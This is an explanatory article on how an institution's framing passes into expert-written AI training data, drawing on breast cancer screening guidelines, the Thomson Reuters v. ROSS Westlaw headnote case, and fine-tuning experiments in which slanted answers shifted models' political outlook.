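# Inherited framing in expert-written training data drawn from one institution's sources

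## What is inherited framing?

Inherited framing is an institution's way of presenting a subject that an AI language model learns from expert-written training examples, without anyone choosing it for the model. It can arise when doctors, lawyers or engineers write or grade example answers using a single organisation's materials. This organisation, called the source institution, might be a medical society, a government agency, a software vendor or a legal publisher such as Westlaw. Even if its materials and the experts' answers are entirely accurate, the answers also reproduce how the institution divides up the subject, which topics it gives the most space, and what it leaves out.

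Breast cancer screening provides an unusually clear example because several respected bodies answer the same simple question differently and publish their reasons. The example makes sense only if the reader knows roughly at which stages developers use expert answers to build a chatbot.

### How developers use expert answers

Developers build a chatbot in stages. In pretraining, they train a model on a huge body of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one), which produces a base model. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide, explains that a base model treats an instruction as text to complete, not as a command. Given the question "When should I start breast cancer screening?", it might add four more questions, as if continuing a web page that lists them.

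Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) changes that. People write questions along with good answers, and developers train the model to reproduce the answers. The method is still next-token prediction, as *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025), a study of preference datasets, notes. For a question x and a written answer with tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, training lowers the quantity

−[log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + …]

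where p is the probability that the model gives to each token in turn. The formula has no separate term for facts. The tokens of "every two years" count in just the same way as the tokens that put the benefits of screening ahead of the harms. In the usual set-up the answer also ends with a marker that it is over, so the model learns to stop where the expert stopped, even if another expert would have gone on to mention a competing guideline.

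After SFT, developers commonly use preference optimisation to make a model more likely to give the kind of answer that raters preferred. The training data consists of preference pairs, each with two answers to one question and a label for the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict the raters' choices, and then adjust the chatbot so that its answers get high scores from the reward model. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), developers adjust the chatbot directly from the pairs, without a reward model.

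Experts supply only part of this material. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), the DPO stage for OLMo 3, an open model, used 125,000 pairs from an automatic rule, 125,000 from a process with GPT-4.1 as judge, and 10,000 longer conversations. Specialists have a larger role in fields like medicine, where they also write the criteria for grading answers. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) reports that 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for HealthBench, a medical test set. Such criteria can also be used in training. In *APTER* (2026), physicians draw up a standing list of what a good medical answer must do, and the developers freeze it before each training run. This work is very expensive, so a fairly small group of experts can end up setting the standard for a large amount of machine-made material.

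Doctors who write training data often use guidelines. *Position* (2026), which argues that medical AI neglects real treatment outcomes, reports that guidelines are in the training text of many medical models. It criticises one example answer for leaving out newer guidelines, but does not suggest that their reasoning about lab measurements might differ.

### What a frame is

Discussions of framing usually start with *Framing* (Entman, 1993), in which a scholar of political communication tried to clarify a term that many disciplines were using loosely. To frame, Entman wrote, is to "select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them more salient", meaning easier to notice and remember. A frame can define a problem, name its causes, pass moral judgment and recommend a remedy, though not every frame does all four. Entman's example is American news coverage during the cold war, which presented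 certain civil wars as problems, blamed communist rebels, condemned them as atheistic aggressors and commended US support for the other side.

A frame can do this without a single false statement. Entman cites an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One would save 200 for certain, and the other had a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. The certain option was chosen by 72%. When the same options were described in terms of deaths (400 will die, or a one-third chance that nobody will), 22% chose the certain one. Entman also writes that journalists can follow all the rules of objective reporting and still leave most of their audience unable to reach a balanced view. He cautions, however, that finding a frame in a text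 does not guarantee that it influenced anybody. Likewise, a frame found in a training set may not have influenced the model trained on it.

Entman's four jobs describe what a frame does. Anyone searching a dataset for frames also needs to know where in an answer to look, and most framing appears in four features. Categories are the groups into which an answer sorts people or things, such as "average risk" and "high risk". Emphasis comes from the order of the points, the space each one gets, and which ones get a number. Omissions are relevant matters that the answer leaves out. The default viewpoint is the unstated position from which the answer is written, such as that of a patient making up her mind or a health service deciding whom to invite.

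### One question, four institutions

Suppose four doctors each write an example answer to "When should I start breast cancer screening?" for a woman at average risk. Screening here means a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. Two much-discussed harms of screening are false alarms and overdiagnosis, which means finding a cancer that would never have caused trouble.

One doctor uses *Breast Cancer* (2024), a statement by the US Preventive Services Task Force, an independent panel that reviews preventive care. Another uses the July 2026 revision of guidance from the American Cancer Society, a charity. A radiologist uses *New ACP Breast Cancer Screening Guidelines May Cost Lives*, in which the American College of Radiology, the radiologists' professional body, attacks a rival guideline from April 2026. A doctor in England uses the October 2025 version of the public guide from the NHS, the UK's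 health service.

| Source institution | Start | Interval | Stop | False alarms | Overdiagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Preventive Services Task Force | 40 | Every two years | 74; evidence insufficient from 75 | 1,376 per 1,000 women over a lifetime of screening | 14 per 1,000 women over a lifetime (4 to 37 across models) |
| American Cancer Society | 45, with the option of 40 | Yearly to 54, then yearly or every two years | When health is poor or life expectancy is under 10 years | Extra tests, distress and cost; no figure | A "small chance"; no figure |
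| American College of Radiology | 40 | Yearly | No fixed age | Usually resolved by more imaging; anxiety "brief" | 10% or less |
| NHS | First invitation at 50 to 53 | Every three years | 71, later on request | Of 100 women screened, 4 need more tests and 1 of those has cancer | The "main risk"; no figure |

All four doctors could write answers faithful to their sources. Depending on which answer she read, a 42-year-old woman would learn that she should already have begun, that she may begin if she likes, or that she will be invited in eight to eleven years.

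Much of the difference in tone comes from emphasis. The Task Force counts false alarms over a lifetime and gets more than one per woman, while the NHS counts them per visit and gets 3 in 100. Screening every two years from 40 to 74 takes 18 visits, so the Task Force's figure is roughly 8 per 100 visits. That is still more than double the NHS figure, but the gap is much smaller than it first appears. The institutions also choose different supporting facts. The NHS explains its starting age by noting that most breast cancers develop after 50, while the College of Radiology points out that a third of breast cancers in Asian, Black and Hispanic women occur before 50. Both statements can be true, but each makes a different starting age seem obvious.

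The categories differ too. The Cancer Society splits women in their forties at 45, while the Task Force treats everyone from 40 to 74 as a single group. The College of Radiology writes of "so-called false positive exams" and prefers to call them recalls, which makes them sound less alarming before any number appears. Neither the Cancer Society nor the NHS gives a figure for overdiagnosis on these pages, though the NHS ranks it above every other risk. The Task Force says that it leaves the cost of screening out of its assessment. It also summarises what other American bodies recommend, so a doctor working from its full statement would see the alternatives, but might not include them in a 150-word answer.

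Comparing the English guide with the radiologists' statement shows the default viewpoint most clearly. The NHS addresses someone who will be invited to screening, and tells her near the top that she can choose whether to take part. The College of Radiology writes as specialists who find cancers, and asks other physicians to "defer to breast cancer diagnosis and treatment experts". Its statement performs all four of Entman's framing functions in about a page. It defines the problem as avoidable death, blames a guideline that relies on outdated information, judges the harms of screening to be "non-lethal" and overstated, and recommends a mammogram every year from 40.

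Researchers at the University of Maryland found something similar in 2023 when they asked ChatGPT about breast cancer. Hana Haver, one of the researchers, said in a statement quoted by Fortune (2023) that its answer on screening gave only the American Cancer Society's recommendations and left out differing advice from the Task Force and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Her colleague Paul Yi observed in Medical Xpress (2023) that such answers can be technically correct and still give a slanted picture.

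### Disputed evidence and different values

The four bodies disagree partly about facts, most clearly about how common overdiagnosis is. Researchers can't observe overdiagnosis in an individual patient, so they estimate it across populations. The Task Force puts it at about 11% to 19% of diagnosed cancers, based on the randomised trials it considers sound. The College of Radiology says well-designed studies give 10% or less, and one of the two bodies could be wrong.

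The benefit of screening women in their forties is also disputed. In pooled trials of women aged 39 to 49, screened women's risk of dying from breast cancer was 0.92 times that of unscreened women. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.75 to 1.02, which is compatible with either a 25% reduction or no benefit. The College of Radiology cites studies in which regular mammography nearly halves the risk of death, but these include observational studies, and women who attend screening may differ in other ways from those who don't. WHYY's *New mammogram guidelines* puts the benefit at 20% to 40% in observational studies and 15% in randomised trials, so a panel's answer depends heavily on how much it trusts each kind of study. Even the UK Age trial, which recruited 160,921 women aged 39 to 41, did not settle the dispute. The BMJ's *Breast cancer* reported that critics called it misleading rhetoric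 to claim the trial showed that screening saved lives. Another trial, AgeX, is testing a wider age range for NHS screening, and the University of Oxford expects its first results on deaths in 2027–28.

Better trials would not remove the rest of the disagreement, because people can accept the same estimates of benefit and harm and still disagree about whether earlier screening is worthwhile. The Task Force estimates from its models that starting screening at 40 instead of 50 averts 1.3 more deaths per 1,000 women over a lifetime, but also causes 2 more overdiagnosed cases and about 60% more false alarms. That is roughly 400 more false alarms and one or two more overdiagnoses for each additional death averted.

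The Task Force's history shows this. Lerner, in *Why Isn't There Agreement on When Women Need to Start Getting Mammograms?*, cites Russell Harris, a former Task Force member, who wrote that the known benefits and harms had barely changed between the 2002 and 2009 recommendations. Two panels had interpreted them differently. In 2016 the Task Force left the weighing to the patient. Under its recommendation, reproduced in *The discordance between evidence and health policy in the United States*, women who valued the potential benefit above the potential harms could choose to start screening in their forties. By 2024 the panel had new evidence, including a rise of 2% a year in breast cancer among women in their forties between 2015 and 2019, and it recommended screening from 40 for everyone at average risk. The evidence had changed, but so had the default viewpoint, because the panel now weighed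 the benefits and harms itself.

The American College of Physicians, which the radiologists were attacking, took the opposite position in *Screening for Breast Cancer in Asymptomatic, Average-Risk Adult Females* (2026). It tells doctors to discuss a woman's values and preferences with her between the ages of 40 and 49, and to screen her every two years if she wants it.

The disagreement over how often to have a mammogram is of both kinds. The Task Force found no randomised trial that directly compared yearly with two-yearly screening and reported deaths. It estimates from models that yearly screening from 40 to 74 leads to roughly 50% more false alarms and 50% more overdiagnosis than screening every two years, and it judges two years the better balance. The College of Radiology argues from the number of lives saved, and yearly screening does better on that measure. A doctor who writes only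 "every two years" in a training example presents a judgment about that balance as if it were a fact like the dose of a drug. Inherited framing therefore matters for value pluralism, which here means the aim that a model serve several reasonable sets of values rather than one.

### Telling it apart from other faults

Checking an answer against its source does not reveal inherited framing, because the two agree. It does let a reviewer catch and correct factual errors, such as a doctor writing that the Task Force recommends yearly mammograms, or giving its 2016 starting age of 50 as current. The check may even penalise a balanced answer. *Measuring Consistency Between Large Language Models’ Responses to Preventive Care Queries* used Task Force recommendations as its standard, and classed as equivocating one model's answer on breastfeeding support, which brought in the patient's goals and her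 doctor's judgment.

Inherited framing differs from a rater's personal bias because it comes from the source the rater uses. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, lists unrepresentative labellers among the weaknesses of both SFT and RLHF. Hiring a wider range of people is a sensible response to that problem, but it does less to reduce inherited framing. Twenty doctors with different temperaments will still produce similar answers if they all copy from one guideline, and a radiologist who privately favours yearly screening will write "every two years" when the Task Force's statement is the reference for the job.

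Inherited framing also differs from a deliberate choice of source. *Position* describes a component of AMIE, a medical AI system, that searches only clinical guidelines, and cites them, when it draws up a treatment plan. The developers chose that design and users can see the citations, though people may still object to it.

Bias from pretraining is the hardest of these to separate out, because pretraining data contains far more text about some institutions than others before experts write any answers. *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* (2026) tested whether models could give correct titles for the guidelines behind their advice. Most did comparatively well with World Health Organization guidelines, while four models scored zero on those of a smaller international body, the ESNM. GPT-5 beat DeepSeek-R1 and two Qwen models for most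 regions but not for mainland China, where the makers of DeepSeek and Qwen are based. These results don't show which stage of training was responsible. The 2023 ChatGPT answer is ambiguous in the same way, because the American Cancer Society's advice is all over the web and pretraining alone might have been enough to produce it. Calling that answer inherited framing would require evidence that the base model leaned towards the Society less or not at all, and that the leaning grew when developers trained the model on answers that experts had written from the Society's pages.

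## How does an institution's framing get into examples that experts write?

Companies that commission training examples have little reason to publish the instructions they give their experts, but a copyright lawsuit made one set public. Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw and its publisher, West, sued ROSS Intelligence, a start-up that had trained its legal search engine on about 25,000 memos. Lawyers had written the memos, working largely from Westlaw. The court records cover the memos from the choice of topics to the final test, which makes this the best-documented case of one publisher's editorial choices passing into training data that experts wrote.

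In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, the appeal ruling of 29 September 2026, Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) describes West's headnotes and the examples written for ROSS. West's editors read court opinions and write headnotes, which are short statements of the points of law in an opinion. Each headnote links to the passage behind it and has a place in the Key Number System, West's classification of legal topics. ROSS wanted its search engine to answer plain-language questions with quotations from opinions. It had about ten million opinions but needed examples of which passages answer which questions, so it hired LegalEase Solutions to write them in memos. Each memo contained one question and four to six passages, which the drafter graded as great, good, topical or irrelevant.

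ROSS (2025) gives the price as $1 million, or $40 a memo, in its opening brief for the appeal. For $40, a lawyer had to come up with a question, find at least four passages and grade them all, and Westlaw's headnotes were an obvious shortcut.

### Choosing the topics

A source institution's table of contents is a convenient list of subjects for examples. According to Thomson Reuters' *Page Proof Brief for Plaintiffs-Appellees* (2025), the project's guides told drafters at LegalEase and its subcontractor, Morae Global, to go through the Key Numbers under each topic and prepare one memo for every unique headnote. One guide used forgery as its example. West divides forgery into 19 main headings, one of which had 293 headnotes and so could supply 293 memos. A heading in the law of perpetuities, which limits how long people can tie up property for future generations, had 42 headnotes.

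Under this procedure, the amount of training data on a subject depends on how many headnotes West's editors wrote about it, even if the drafters have no opinion about which areas of law matter most. A point the editors covered hundreds of times can produce hundreds of memos, while a point they skipped produces none. At the June 2026 hearing, ROSS's lawyer Mark Davies stressed that the memos drew on only 0.08% of West's 28 million headnotes (Third Circuit, *Transcript from the audio recording of the oral argument*, 2026). That matters for copyright, but a larger share would still have left out anything West had not written a headnote about.

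This part is the least certain. Thomson Reuters wrote its brief to win a case, although the brief does reproduce pages from the guides. Judge Stephanos Bibas, who decided the case in the lower court, was more cautious. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* (Bibas, 2025), he wrote that the parties still disputed whether and how ROSS had used the Key Number System, and he made no new decision on it.

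### Wording the question

The evidence for the next step, from headnotes to questions, is much firmer. Montgomery-Reeves found that drafters used thousands of headnotes to create their questions because headnotes were "an easy way" to frame them. One guide shows drafters how to turn the headnote "Under Nevada law, abandonment of property may be inferred from acts done" into the question "May abandonment of property under Nevada Law be inferred from acts done". Bibas noted that the guide also prohibited simply pasting headnotes into the memos, but in this example lawyers had to change very little.

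A question like that already contains a good deal of framing. Someone who finds a boat left on her land might ask whether she can keep it, how long she has to wait, or whether she must look for the owner. The memo's question starts from the legal category of abandonment, so it suits someone who already knows that category is relevant. The expected answer is also yes, because the drafter wrote the question from a statement that West had published as correct.

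West's guidelines for editors separate points of law from the facts of a case and from the court's reasoning. Editors try to keep each headnote under 800 characters and to convey the "most important points" of the opinion. A question written from a headnote will therefore usually ask for a rule. It won't cover why the court adopted the rule or whom the rule disadvantages unless the drafter adds that.

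Small changes in wording can matter too. The real headnotes and questions are under seal, so Bibas made up an example from *Feist*, a copyright case in which the Supreme Court wrote that "original" "means only that the work was independently created by the author" and has at least some minimal creativity. Bibas's imaginary headnote leaves out "only", and so does the question he derives from it. Both are accurate, but readers can infer from "only" that the test is easy to pass, and a language model trained on the shorter version would learn the definition without that hint.

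Next-Generation Legal Research and Technology Platforms (2025), a group of legal technology developers who supported ROSS, argued that West's editors add almost nothing. The group said that a headnote has to state a court's point briefly and faithfully, which can be done in only a few ways, and that an editor who got creative would be doing the job badly. This is a fairly strong objection about wording, but it doesn't address selection. At the Third Circuit hearing, Judge Emil Bove discussed a headnote that ROSS's side considered a straight copy of the opinion. He pointed out that the editor had picked three sentences from a longer paragraph, having "thought about what was salient", which is almost the same language Entman used to define framing.

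Both sides had reasons to exaggerate, because copyright protects only original work. Thomson Reuters needed its editors' choices to look creative, and ROSS needed them to look mechanical. The legal test for originality is also very easy to meet, so a finding that the editors made choices doesn't mean those choices leaned in a particular direction.

Montgomery-Reeves asked Davies at the hearing whether ROSS could have written its questions from the opinions themselves, and Davies agreed that it could. Using the headnotes saved time but also brought West's choices into the questions.

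### Writing and grading the answers

When experts write examples for a chatbot, they next compose an answer in prose. In doing so, they can copy the source's order, vocabulary and hedging along with its facts, as the four doctors did in the breast screening example. The ROSS memo drafters had less room to do this because every answer was a quotation from a court. They chose the passages and graded them.

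The grades often followed Westlaw too. Montgomery-Reeves found that the passages graded great were "most frequently" the ones that Westlaw had linked to the headnote behind the question. In those memos, an editor at West had written the sentence that became the question and had also picked the passage that became the best answer.

ROSS describes the grades as the LegalEase lawyer's opinion, and says that using headnotes for the questions let the lawyers concentrate on researching the answers. That could also be true. A lawyer who starts from a headnote can click through to the passage it summarizes. That passage will usually answer her question very well, because she wrote the question from the summary, and she would be right to grade it "great". But another case might explain the problem better, or a later one might limit the rule. She will only find those cases if she searches for them,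 and $40 a memo doesn't pay for much research.

The training also uses the bad answers. "You need that wrong answer," Davies told the judges. ROSS turned the four grades into numbers from 0 to 3 and used them to train LambdaMART, an open-source program that learns to rank items. The program adjusts itself until it tends to rank passages with better grades higher, then applies what it has learned to new questions. If the great passages mostly come from West's links and the irrelevant ones mostly don't, the program may learn some of what West's editors look for in a passage and treat it as relevance.

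Probably little of West's phrasing survived the processing. ROSS removed common words such as "is" and "of", reduced the others to their dictionary forms, and described each question and passage with 27 numerical features. ROSS says that the trained system kept none of the memos' wording. A missing "only" would probably have made no difference to such a system. But the choice of passage to pair with a question could have mattered, because the features and grades recorded that pairing. Supervised fine-tuning has no comparable filter, so the model is trained on the expert's phrasing and emphasis as well as the content.

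### Checking for correctness

A reviewer who checked the best answers in the ROSS memos would have found nothing to correct, because the answers quoted real judicial opinions and most of the quotations were highly relevant to the question.

ROSS also tested its system on held-back memos, and its lawyers told Bibas that it had used 80% of the memos for initial training and 20% for later validation. Developers hold examples back to check that a system hasn't just memorised its training data. But the held-back memos came from the same project as the rest, with the same kind of questions and the same tendency to grade West's links as great. A system would probably have scored very well if it ranked passages exactly as West's editors would, and it would have lost marks if it preferred equally good passages from elsewhere. The same problem can arise if a medical company writes a chatbot's training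 answers from one guideline and then tests it on more answers from that guideline.

### Would the lawyers have written the same questions anyway?

Nobody asked a second group of lawyers to write memos without Westlaw, so it's hard to say how different their questions would have been. Some evidence suggests that the choice of publisher mattered. Thomson Reuters told the court that its competitor Lexis words its headnotes differently and organises the law in its own way. Thomson Reuters' lawyer, Dale Cendali, said at the hearing that different people writing headnotes for the same case would "probably do it differently". Saying so was in the company's interest, but a library expert hired by ROSS also admitted that West's classification was not the only one available.

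*Don't Blame the Annotator* (Parmar, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) examined 14 collections of test questions for language models. The questions were written by crowdworkers (people who do small paid tasks online), whose instructions included about eight sample questions on average. For each collection, the researchers found the most common word pattern in the samples and searched for it in the crowdworkers' questions. On average, the pattern appeared in 72.7% of the samples and 60.5% of the crowdworkers' questions. In one collection about the duration of events, all the samples used "how long", and so did 87.6% of the crowdworkers' questions. In five of the collections, the pattern was more common in the crowdworkers' questions than in the samples.

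To test whether people wrote "how long" just because it is the natural way to ask about duration, the researchers compared questions that people wrote with and without samples in front of them, for two of the collections. The pattern was much rarer without samples, which suggests that the samples caused a good part of the repetition.

Parmar and colleagues then measured how the repetition affected models. They trained the model T5 only on questions that contained the pattern, then tested it on questions with and without the pattern. Scores on questions without it were 24.5% lower on average for the smaller version of T5 and 8.3% lower for the larger one. Training on the full collections, which included questions without the pattern, reduced the gaps to 7.1% and 2.6%. The pattern was also in 62% of the test questions, so an ordinary test made the models look more capable than they were. ROSS's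 held-back memos had a similar weakness.

The study only counted word patterns, and a habit of writing "how long" is very different from a point of view. Its models are also tiny by today's standards, and the larger ones already performed better. Specialists may also behave differently from crowdworkers. They might notice a pattern and resist it, or follow it more closely because they trust the authority it comes from. Still, the study gives good reason to expect people who see a few examples to write more like them. The crowdworkers saw about eight examples for a whole task, while a drafter who followed the ROSS guides had a headnote to copy from for every memo.

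### What the ruling does and doesn't establish

The Third Circuit upheld Bibas's decision that the headnotes were protected by copyright and that ROSS's use of them was not fair use, the legal exception that permits some copying. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* describes the ruling as the first by a US appeals court on whether AI training can be fair use. Bibas had compared 2,830 headnotes with the memo questions and the opinions, and found that 2,243 of them had been copied too obviously for a jury to doubt. That finding matters most here because it shows that the drafters followed their source very closely.

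The legal result matters less here, because a publisher's choices can shape a dataset whether or not the publisher owns them. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) objects that the judges got the merger doctrine wrong, which says that nobody can own a sentence if there are hardly any other ways to express its idea. But if ROSS had won, the memos would still have contained the same questions and grades.

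The case also provides no evidence about a model's outlook. ROSS's system ran a keyword search, ranked the passages it found and returned them word for word, without generating any text of its own. Its users never saw a headnote. Any influence from West would have shown up in the ranking, and ROSS says that even this would have faded as the system learned from its users' searches. Nobody measured whether the rankings favoured West's view of the law, or trained a second system on memos from another source for comparison.

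ROSS and Thomson Reuters disagree about whether anyone chose West's material for ROSS's system. ROSS says it expected LegalEase to use any reliable database and learned only later that the questions came from headnotes. If so, the memos fit the definition of inherited framing very well, because ROSS ordered legal questions and received West's selection of them. Thomson Reuters says that ROSS wanted Westlaw's content from the start and turned to LegalEase after being refused a subscription. Even in that version, ROSS wanted a quick supply of good questions and answers, and nothing suggests that it cared how West divides up the law. By contrast, Thomson Reuters deliberately trained its own search tool, WestSearch Plus, on West's headnotes, so that tool's framing came from its owner's choice.

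ROSS's lawyers told the appeal court that the search engine drew its answers from primary law "without the editorial scaffolding" of Westlaw and Lexis. That was true of what users saw, but many of the memos used to train the search engine had been made from such editorial material.

### Did West's categories shape how lawyers think?

Several legal scholars argued decades ago that the Key Number System was not a neutral filing scheme. Robert Berring, a law librarian and professor at Berkeley, wrote in the 1980s and 1990s that West's digest, the index built on the Key Numbers, had given American lawyers a set of categories to think with as well as a way to find cases. In his view, lawyers came to see a legal problem as a matter of finding the right heading.

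Richard Delgado and Jean Stefancic took the argument further in *Why Do We Tell the Same Stories?* (1989). They looked at three systems lawyers relied on: the subject headings of the Library of Congress, the *Index to Legal Periodicals* and West's digest. They compared them to DNA because each helps existing ideas reproduce. A lawyer who uses these systems will easily find arguments that resemble earlier ones, but an argument that fits no heading is harder to find and may never occur to the lawyer. Delgado and Stefancic thought this favoured small reforms over deeper ones.

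Daniel Dabney, who worked on classification at West's parent company, gave the main reply in *The Universe of Thinkable Thoughts* (2007). He pointed to what librarians call literary warrant, the principle that a subject gets a heading when enough documents discuss it. West's categories follow what judges write, so if the system looks conservative, that is largely because court opinions are. West's editors are instructed to follow the court's language where they can, which supports this reply. So does ROSS's claim that the top-level topics mostly match the subjects taught in law schools.

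That last fact could support either side. West may have copied the subjects that lawyers already recognised, or law schools may teach those subjects partly because generations of lawyers have looked up cases under West's headings. According to ROSS, the system goes back to a scheme devised by two New York attorneys, Benjamin and Austin Abbott, and in 1889 West bought the digest that used it. After so long, it is very hard to tell which influenced the other. Berring, Delgado and Stefancic argued from history and examples, and no one could run an experiment in which half of the country's lawyers learned to research with a different index.

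Editors also decide much that literary warrant doesn't settle. It can explain why a subject has a heading, but not why the heading sits under one branch of law rather than another, or why a case that touches on three subjects appears under two. Thomson Reuters emphasised this freedom when defending its copyright, telling the Third Circuit in 2025 that the Key Number System reflects creative choices about how to organise the law. Bibas agreed that there are many logical ways to organise it and that West chose one.

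The argument may still apply to newer search technology. Berring expected full-text search to weaken the influence of the old categories, since lawyers could search the opinions directly. ROSS went further by letting them ask questions in plain English. But if Thomson Reuters is right about the drafting guides, the examples used to train ROSS's system to recognise a good answer came from working through the Key Numbers one heading at a time. Lawyers who had stopped using the digest could still have been getting search results that it had helped to shape, with no headings on the screen to show its influence.

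## Does accurate but one-sided training material change a model's outlook?

Unlike ROSS's search engine, a chatbot can express a point of view in its own sentences. Experiments have shown that training a chatbot on slanted answers about one subject can change what it writes about others, sometimes after only 50 examples, but the size of the change varies greatly from model to model. These experiments are indirect evidence about inherited framing, because in most of them researchers asked a language model to write slanted answers, while an expert working from a guideline is trying to be correct.

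### Three answers to every economics question

The most relevant tests come from Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*. They had a language model answer 200 economics questions in dry academic prose, giving each question a right-leaning, a left-leaning and a balanced answer. One prompt, for example, told the model to be an economist whose framework "emphasizes market efficiency". They then trained a separate copy of GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, on each set of answers. The design resembles a matched-source experiment, in which researchers train copies of one model on the same questions answered from different institutions' materials and compare the copies, but these answers were not drawn from any institution's materials.

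One question is what determines the best tax base. In the right-leaning answer, taxes on capital and profits carry large efficiency costs, and high rates often reduce revenue. In the left-leaning answer, capital income is concentrated among the rich, and well-designed taxes can reach it without massive avoidance. In the balanced answer, the best base depends on a trade-off among efficiency, fairness and the cost of administration. The researchers checked, using keyword filters and by reading the answers themselves, that every answer stayed within economics.

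They call the answers "factually-defensible", a weaker standard than accurate. The two slanted tax answers differ in emphasis, but they also disagree about how much avoidance a tax on capital would cause, so at least one of them must be wrong about that. The economics sets therefore include factual disagreement, unlike the breast screening answers, where four doctors could all report true things and still leave different impressions.

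To see how far the slant spread, the researchers asked each copy about 500 questions on other matters, such as criminal justice, medicine, history before 1900 and cultural taste. GPT-4.1 also acted as judge, scoring every answer from 0 (right-wing) to 1 (left-wing). For a question p, the shift is

Δ(p) = average score after training − average score before training

with each average taken over repeated answers to the same question. A negative number is a move to the right and a positive one a move to the left. The researchers repeated part of the work on Gemma-3 12B, a smaller open model from Google.

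| Training answers | Examples | Average shift, GPT-4.1 | Average shift, Gemma-3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right-leaning economics | 200 | −0.19 | −0.04 |
| Left-leaning economics | 200 | +0.17 | +0.09 |
| Balanced economics | 200 | about −0.05 | −0.06 |
| Right-leaning business and finance | 62 | −0.14 | not reported |
| Left-leaning business and finance | 62 | +0.13 | not reported |
| Workplace advice | 50 | +0.15 | +0.05 |

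Training copies of GPT-4.1 on the two slanted economics sets shifted their answers by similar amounts in opposite directions, each nearly a fifth of the whole scale. The right-leaning copy moved most on criminal justice (−0.32) and the environment (−0.25), although neither set mentioned prisons or pollution. Its answers to harmless questions about hobbies, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing, barely moved, so training had not pushed every score the same way.

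A language model used as a judge may have political leanings, so the researchers also ran two tests without one. In the first, the models chose between a left-wing and a right-wing option in 159 questions. The left-leaning copy picked the left-wing option 84% of the time, the balanced copy 60% and the right-leaning copy 23%. The second test used 1,506 survey questions that the Pew Research Center had put to Americans, and measured how much closer each model's answers were to Democrats' than to Republicans'. The original model scored +0.047, the left-leaning copy +0.072 and the right-leaning copy +0.008. Both tests showed a shift in outlook, but it was uneven across topics. The left- and right-leaning copies differed sharply on guns but hardly at all on race, automation or trust in science.

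The researchers sampled 20 answers to each of eight open questions of the form "What do you think about immigrants?" The right-leaning copy gave an extreme answer 28% of the time, compared with 0% for the original model and 1% for the left-leaning copy. When asked about Black people, for instance, the right-leaning copy attributed remaining disparities mainly to skills and preferences, not discrimination. A developer who had read all 200 economics answers would have had little reason to expect such answers.

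Graham and colleagues seem to have trained each model only once. Their confidence intervals therefore show how much the results depend on the choice of test questions, but not whether a second training run would have produced the same shift.

### The balanced set also moved the model

Even the balanced economics answers moved GPT-4.1 slightly to the right on most subjects, with shifts of 0.11 on criminal justice and 0.10 on the environment. Graham and colleagues conclude that "balanced" economics still has right-wing implications relative to the original model. The balanced tax answer makes this plausible, because it starts with efficiency and then introduces fairness as a competing concern. That order might seem neutral to an economist but not to a trade unionist.

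However, the original model already leaned slightly left. GPT-4.1's score on economics questions held back from training fell from 0.54 to 0.50, the exact middle of the judge's scale, after training on the balanced answers. Gemma moved from 0.58 to 0.52 across other subjects. So the balanced answers may have pulled both models towards the centre instead of giving them a new slant. Which description is fairer depends on whether the middle of the scale is really neutral, which the experiment can't establish.

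The balanced set moved Gemma further right than the right-leaning set did, which political slant alone can't explain. Another copy, trained on accurate answers about food safety, also moved by −0.03. Dry, factual prose may have made Gemma's answers blander and brought their scores closer to the middle, whatever the subject. When Gemma had to choose between two options, the right-leaning set had the larger effect, as expected. It cut left-wing choices by 18 percentage points, compared with about 7 for the balanced set.

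The balanced GPT-4.1 copy also helps in judging the extreme answers. On 85 questions, many of them leading, that probed for extreme right-wing views, the original model scored 0.14 for extremity in a repeat test. The right-leaning copy scored 0.40 and the balanced copy 0.29. The balanced copy, whose training answers took no side, therefore showed more than half of the right-leaning copy's increase, which suggests that the slant did not cause all of it. On the eight open questions, the balanced copy gave no extreme answers.

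### Workplace advice and a supplement catalogue

The economics answers were written to be political. Graham and colleagues also built datasets that a business might use, and these resemble expert-written data more closely.

The workplace set has only 50 examples, written in the style of a human resources consultant. Its answers treat individual complaints as signs of a structural problem, use the language of legal compliance and take the affected employee's side. When asked about bringing everyone back to the office five days a week, the consultant starts with the burden on carers and disabled staff, while a consultant hired to cut office costs might have started with something else. The set has its own categories, emphasis and default viewpoint, to use the terms from the breast screening example. Training on it moved GPT-4.1 to the left by 0.15 on average, about 90% as much as training on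 200 openly left-leaning economics answers. None of the trained model's answers to the eight open questions were extreme.

This is perhaps the most worrying result for anyone commissioning expert answers, because a company could easily buy a set like this without thinking of it as political. But the answers do more than select facts. One gives a manager the opinion that office mandates "tend to be about control and real estate", which is a judgment about motives. Experts who stuck to a professional body's published guidance would probably produce milder answers.

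Another dataset imitates a company that sells food supplements. Some research supports every claim, and every dose is within the range researchers have studied, but the answers emphasise whatever favours the company's products and end by inviting the customer to buy. Of all the datasets in the study, this one most resembles answers written from one vendor's materials. After training on 50 of these answers, GPT-4.1 was less likely to challenge users who described dangerous beliefs or plans, such as giving up a necessary medicine, and its score for pushing back fell from 0.74 to 0.59.

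The supplement result shows that answers can pass a fact check and still make a model less safe, but it doesn't show whether the sales talk or some other feature of the answers was responsible. The right-leaning business and finance answers, which had nothing to do with health, lowered the same score even further, to 0.51. The left-leaning business answers left it almost unchanged at 0.73.

### The same facts in a different voice

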